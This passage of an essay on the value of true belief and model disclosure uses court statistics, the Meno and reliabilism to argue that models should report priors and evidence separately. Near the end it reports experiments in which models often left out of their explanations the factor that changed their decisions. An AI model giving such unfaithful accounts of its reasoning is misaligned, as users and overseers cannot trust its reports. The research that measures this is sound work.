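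Ross doesn't think courts should always accept bare statistics, since public confidence in verdicts also matters. But he rejects the argument that courts must refuse them because an individual who had only statistics shouldn't form a firm belief. An individual can hedge, while a court has to find for one side or the other. For example, someone who learns of strong DNA evidence that a neighbor is a murderer can decline to lend the neighbor a key without deciding whether the neighbor is guilty. A model can usually hedge too, by giving a probability and its basis, unless its developer or user demands a yes or no.

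### Whether the source makes a true answer more valuable

Philosophers have asked since Plato whether a true belief is worth more if it has a good source. In the *Meno*, Socrates observes that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets travelers there just as well as a guide who knows the way. He suggests that knowledge is still better because it is more stable. People tend to lose their true opinions unless they work out why those opinions are true.

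*Reliabilism* is the view, associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a true belief counts as knowledge only if a reliable process produced it. Linda Zagzebski objected that this doesn't explain why knowledge is worth more than mere true belief, since a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Philosophers call this the *swamping problem* because the value of having a true belief seems to swamp any value the reliable process might add.

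Goldman and Erik Olsson replied in 2009 that a person who used a reliable method is likely to use it again, and so is more likely to be right next time. In *Knowledge and the value of cognitive ability* (2013), Carter, Jarvis and Rubin argue that even if knowledge has no special value of its own, it matters because of its connection with cognitive abilities. In both replies, the extra value lies outside the single true belief.

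The same distinction applies to models. A correct yes helps a sick patient just as much whichever model gave it. But a clinic choosing a model will depend on thousands of answers it hasn't seen yet, and how the model reaches its answers helps predict how good those will be. The clinic can therefore reasonably accept a lucky answer and still reject the model that produced it.

A model that consults the evidence isn't always more reliable than one that ignores it. In this clinic, always saying yes is more reliable than following the test, but it could be much less reliable across many clinics. Whether the prior-driven policy is good depends on where people will use it, so we can't judge the policy from the score for a single answer.

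### What a model should disclose

A model can prevent most double counting by reporting the prior and the evidence separately. After a negative test in the clinic, it could report three things:

- About 95% of patients referred to this clinic have the disease.
- This patient's test was negative, which is nine times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones.
- Together, these give a 68% chance of disease.

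The doctor can then replace any figure that doesn't fit the patient. If only 80% of the patients referred by a particular colleague have the disease, the same negative result gives odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. A forensic scientist would stop at the second figure and leave out the combined probability, but it is worth including here because many doctors neglect base rates.

A model that has not looked at the evidence should disclose this before giving its answer. In the clinic, it could write, "I have not seen the patient's test result. My best guess is yes, because about 95% of referred patients have the disease." It should also state whether the 95% comes from the clinic's records or from memory, whether a test result was available, and what evidence would change its answer. Here, two independent negative tests would be enough, but one would not. The doctor can then decide whether further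 testing is worthwhile.

The disclosure should not depend on the model's own account alone. In Tafveez's experiments, models changed 48% to 80% of a selected set of decisions to skip the evidence when it was presented as a named report to search for instead of scattered records. They mentioned the new presentation in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. When Tafveez raised the stated probability of a problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. A software log is a better record of which files a model opened, although it can't show whether they affected the answer.

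How much a model should disclose depends on what the user could lose. Thomson thinks a speaker can say "I know there's cold chicken in the icebox" from memory if the listener risks only a wasted trip to the kitchen. If a mistake would be terrible, the speaker should get up and look. By the same standard, a model can name the capital of Australia without adding that it didn't run a search. If a doctor is about to operate, the model should open the test result or say plainly that it hasn't.
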